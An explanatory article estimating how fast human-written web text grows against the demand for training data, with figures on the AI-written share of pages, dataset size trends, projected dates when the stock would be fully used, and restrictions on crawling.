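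Each team also compared its results with those of a commercial detector from the same developer. Pew found similar overall shares with both. But Visokay and colleagues show that the commercial and open detectors tend to miss the same texts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is probably more useful for measuring the growth of text, since pages with hardly any text add little to the stock.

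Some studies measure the AI share of newly published pages rather than of all pages online. Dolezal and colleagues put it at 35% of new websites by mid-2025. Visokay and colleagues report that the marketing firm Graphite found the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if the AI share of new pages has levelled off, the AI share of all pages online will keep rising until the two are equal.

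The AI share of all pages is rising surprisingly fast, though. Suppose that 35% of new pages are AI-written and that the total number of pages stays the same. For the AI share to go from 16% to 24% in a year, new pages would have to replace about 42% of all pages, far more than we would expect from link rot. The AI share of new pages may have risen above 35%, or site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI. The crawler probably also contributes by oversampling fresh pages, in which case 24% is too high for the web as a whole.

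### What this leaves for human text

If the AI share goes from 16% to 24% in a year, the human share falls from 84% to 76%. For the number of human-written pages to stay the same, the total has to grow by 84/76 − 1, or about 10.5%. This is slightly more than the top of Epoch AI's range.

Pew's figures imply a slower change. On .com sites, which make up most of its sample, Bestvater and colleagues found that the AI share rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026. With that rise, the total has to grow by only about 4.3% for the human-written amount to stay the same.

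| Growth in all pages | Growth in human pages, AI share from 16% to 24% | Growth in human pages, AI share from 5.5% to 9.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9.5% | −4.1% |
| 5% | −5.0% | +0.7% |
| 10% | −0.5% | +5.5% |

The number of human-written pages could therefore be falling by almost a tenth a year or growing by about 5%. For it to grow faster, the total number of pages would have to grow faster than Epoch AI considers likely, or AI-written text would have to increase more slowly than either study found.

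The table counts pages, and the number of human-written tokens could change at a different rate if AI-written pages are longer or shorter than human ones. Some of the apparent decline also comes from people using a model to revise their own writing. If the crawler's bias toward new pages exaggerates the rise in AI-written text, human-written pages on the standing web have declined less than the table suggests.

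The change also varies widely between sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 12% of pages on the most prominent domains contained AI-written text, compared with 27.5% on the least prominent, which include many small business and personal sites. The share was about 6% on .gov and .edu sites and almost 30% on .com sites. A developer who trains mainly on prominent or institutional sites would therefore see AI-written text replace human text more slowly.

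Pages written by people remain in Common Crawl's earlier archives after they drop out of the latest crawl. A developer who combines all the crawls therefore has a stock of human text that can only grow, although the amount added each year may be shrinking.

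## How does that growth compare with the demand for training data?

The stock of text grows by about 7% a year in the people-based model and by between 0% and 10% in the page-based estimate. Training datasets have grown much faster, though the rate depends on which AI models one counts.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues cautiously reported that language datasets were growing by more than 50% a year. Their central estimate was 69%, or a doubling every 15.8 months, with an interval from about 50% to 110%. For the 2024 version, they used about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found 2.4-fold growth a year. A later data insight by Epoch AI puts the rate at 3.7-fold, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives 2.7-fold for frontier models, the most advanced of their time.

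Part of the spread probably comes from small academic models. The 3.7-fold trend covers "notable" models. According to the notes to a similar chart in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's report, a model can be notable for a benchmark record or more than 1,000 citations, among other things. The list therefore includes many models trained on less than a million words up to 2020, but hardly any after that. This makes the trend steeper than the growth of the largest datasets alone.

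The measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Dataset size grew 4.6-fold a year from OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to Qwen3, compared with 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 and 1.7-fold a year from GNMT, a translation system that Google trained in 2016 on slightly more data than GPT-3.

The calculations below mostly use a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, which is close to the rate since GPT-3. At that rate the largest dataset doubles every nine and a half months, while a stock that grows by 5% a year takes 14 years to double.

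### When would the largest dataset equal the stock?

Suppose that the effective stock is $S$ and grows by a share $g$ each year, while the largest dataset is $D$ and grows by a factor $f$. After $t$ years the stock is $S(1+g)^t$ and the dataset is $D f^t$. Setting the two equal gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln\left(f/(1+g)\right)}$$

Epoch AI put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April of that year, on 15 trillion tokens. The table shows how many more years it would take for training to use the full stock.

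| Yearly growth of datasets | Stock grows 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| 2.4-fold | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 3.7-fold | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

If demand for training data grows 2.4-fold a year, raising the stock's annual growth rate from 0% to 10% delays full use of the stock by only five months. A four-year delay would require the stock to grow by about 60% a year. Villalobos and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote on how sensitive their forecast is to the stock's growth rate.

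How soon demand catches up with the stock depends more on the stock's size than on its growth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, so if the stock grows 5% a year, demand would catch up in 2.3 to 5.1 years. The growth of demand matters most, and if demand grows slowly, the growth of the stock starts to matter too.

Counting 3.6 years from April 2024 gives late 2027. The median forecast by Villalobos and colleagues is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They weight two projections equally. One extends the past trend in dataset sizes, and the other uses projected computing power to estimate how much data developers would want. The second projection slows after about 2030, as computing power becomes harder to scale up.

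The projection also assumes compute-optimal training, meaning the mix of model size and data that gives the best performance for a given amount of computing power. For ordinary "dense" models, this is about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model). Developers often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means 100 tokens per parameter and takes about 2.2 times as much data for the same computing power. Epoch AI calculated that this would bring full use of the stock forward to 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would bring it forward to 2025. Full use by 2025 does not seem to have happened, since Qwen3's dataset was only about a ninth of the stock.

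### Why the 2022 forecast was earlier

The 2022 paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024, about four years before the newer median. The growth rate of the stock explains almost none of this difference, since the 2022 rate for high-quality text, 4% to 5%, is in the middle of the later range.

The estimated size of the stock changed. According to Epoch AI, counting filtered web pages raised the estimate fivefold from about 10 trillion tokens, and counting repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5, making it 10 to 25 times as large overall. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year and the stock grows 5% a year, that increase makes the stock last 2.8 to 3.9 years longer, which accounts for most of the shift.

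Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private text from closed platforms and messaging apps could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens but, by the same arithmetic, would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half.

### Where the growth rate does matter

Once a developer trains on the entire stock, the human text in its datasets can grow no faster than the stock itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal dataset for $C$ operations is

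$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\, C}$$

so twice as much data goes with four times as much computing power. If the stock grows by 5% a year, it supports only about 10% more compute-optimal training a year, and if it grows by 10%, about 21% more. By comparison, Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To keep up with that, datasets would have to grow 2.2-fold.

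Even 10% may be too high an estimate for human text, since developers may have less of it to add each year even if they keep their old crawls.

Developers could keep improving models for a while by making them larger without adding data. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring the same gains as up to 100 times more compute-optimal training before the gains level off. Developers could also, in principle, pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year. That is about 88 trillion tokens, or 17% of their median estimate for the indexed web. Wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the researchers don't consider this economical for general training.

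Other kinds of data look more promising. Epoch AI expects that developers may use up human text before 2030 and still be able to keep scaling. Images, video and audio might enlarge the supply tenfold or more, although The Decoder's summary of an earlier Epoch study puts the expected increase at only threefold. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from an extra hour of video.

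Synthetic data, or text that models generate for training, can grow almost without limit. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that in the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of tokens of human data led to trillions of generated tokens. Total training data can therefore keep growing quickly while the human-written part hardly grows.

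### Has demand kept growing since 2024?

Training datasets kept growing at their earlier rate for about a year. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 that September, and 30 trillion for Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. The increase from Llama 3 to Qwen3 is a factor of 2.4 in just over a year, which matches the earlier trend. But Qwen3's dataset is partly synthetic and Llama 4's includes images and video, so the amount of human-written text grew less than these totals did.

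With one exception, the other models on the list from mid-2025 don't continue the rise. Kimi K2 used 16 trillion tokens and GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, listed at 150 trillion. That number is hard to believe, because a smaller version released the same day is listed at 23 trillion. It was probably calculated from the computing power used in training, since dividing the estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations by six and by the 5.1 billion parameters that the model uses for each token gives 160 trillion. In that case, the number would also reflect computing power that OpenAI spent on later stages of training.

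The largest developers rarely publish dataset sizes, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. How many tokens this allows depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters:

| Tokens per parameter | Largest dataset with 10²⁶ operations |
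|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal for dense models) | 18 trillion |
| 60 | 32 trillion |
| 200 (roughly as in Llama 3-70B) | 58 trillion |
| 600 | 100 trillion |

If datasets had continued to grow 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3, the largest would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by mid-2026. Training on that many tokens with 10²⁶ operations would take 30 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Most Claude models were therefore probably trained on far fewer tokens than the trend implies.

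The 60 in the table is Vladimir Nesov's guess for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It comes from a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). backslashN also points to a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which leaves even less for the initial training on text.

But the full-use date depends on the largest dataset, whose size can't be inferred from a statement about most models. Nesov thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If all of that computation had gone into text at 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have used 41 trillion tokens.

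Two other trends suggest that demand could grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew at the same pace, compute-optimal datasets would grow only 1.6-fold a year. Training methods are also improving. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because models learn more from the same data.

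机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the statement, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Computing power would still matter for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If developers kept to that limit, compute-optimal datasets would stop growing at roughly their present size, and the full-use date might never come.

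Suppose instead that the largest dataset at the end of 2026 is still 36 trillion tokens, all of it human text, and that the stock has grown by 5% a year since 2024. If demand then grows 2.4-fold a year, the largest dataset would use the whole stock in 2029. If demand grows 1.6-fold a year, that would happen in 2032. At the 1.6-fold rate, the growth of the stock matters, since the date would be 2031 with 0% annual growth and 2033 with 10%.

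### Text that developers can no longer collect

All of these dates assume that developers may use the whole effective stock, but many site owners now object. They usually do so through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured these restrictions in *Consent in Crisis*, a Data Provenance Initiative study of 14,000 web domains behind three large training datasets. One of these was C4, a cleaned sample of Common Crawl from 2019. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions closed off at least 5% of all tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from the most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service, which crawlers can't easily read, restricted 45% of C4.

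Such losses have only a small effect on the full-use date. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year and the stock grows 5% a year, losing 5% of the stock brings the date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% brings it forward by about nine months. Developers who copied the pages earlier still have them, though whether they may use the copies is a legal question.

Access to new text is a bigger problem, because owners of active sites are the most likely to restrict it. Suppose people add text equal to 10% of the stock each year and 5% disappears, so the stock grows by 5%. If owners restrict 28% of the new text, the text that developers may collect grows by only 2.2%. If owners also restrict existing pages equal to 3% of the stock that year, the collectable text shrinks while the total stock still grows.

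Technical blocks are harder to ignore than robots.txt. In July 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that serves about a fifth of the web, began to block AI crawlers by default on new sites that join its network, though owners can choose to let the crawlers in. The default mainly affects future text, since it applies to sites as they sign up.

### Is Sutskever right that data is not growing?

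At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing but "the data is not growing because we have but one internet". He said that AI had reached "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuel.

Taken literally, the remark is probably wrong for all text, since people and models keep adding to the web, but it could be right for human-written pages on the standing web. It is a good comparison with computing power, which grows fivefold a year, because next to that it makes little difference whether text grows by 0% or 10%.

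The "peak data" claim is harder to defend if it means developers had already used most of the available text. The largest disclosed training dataset at the time, Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, was about 6% of the effective stock. Less than five months later, Alibaba released a model trained on twice as many tokens.
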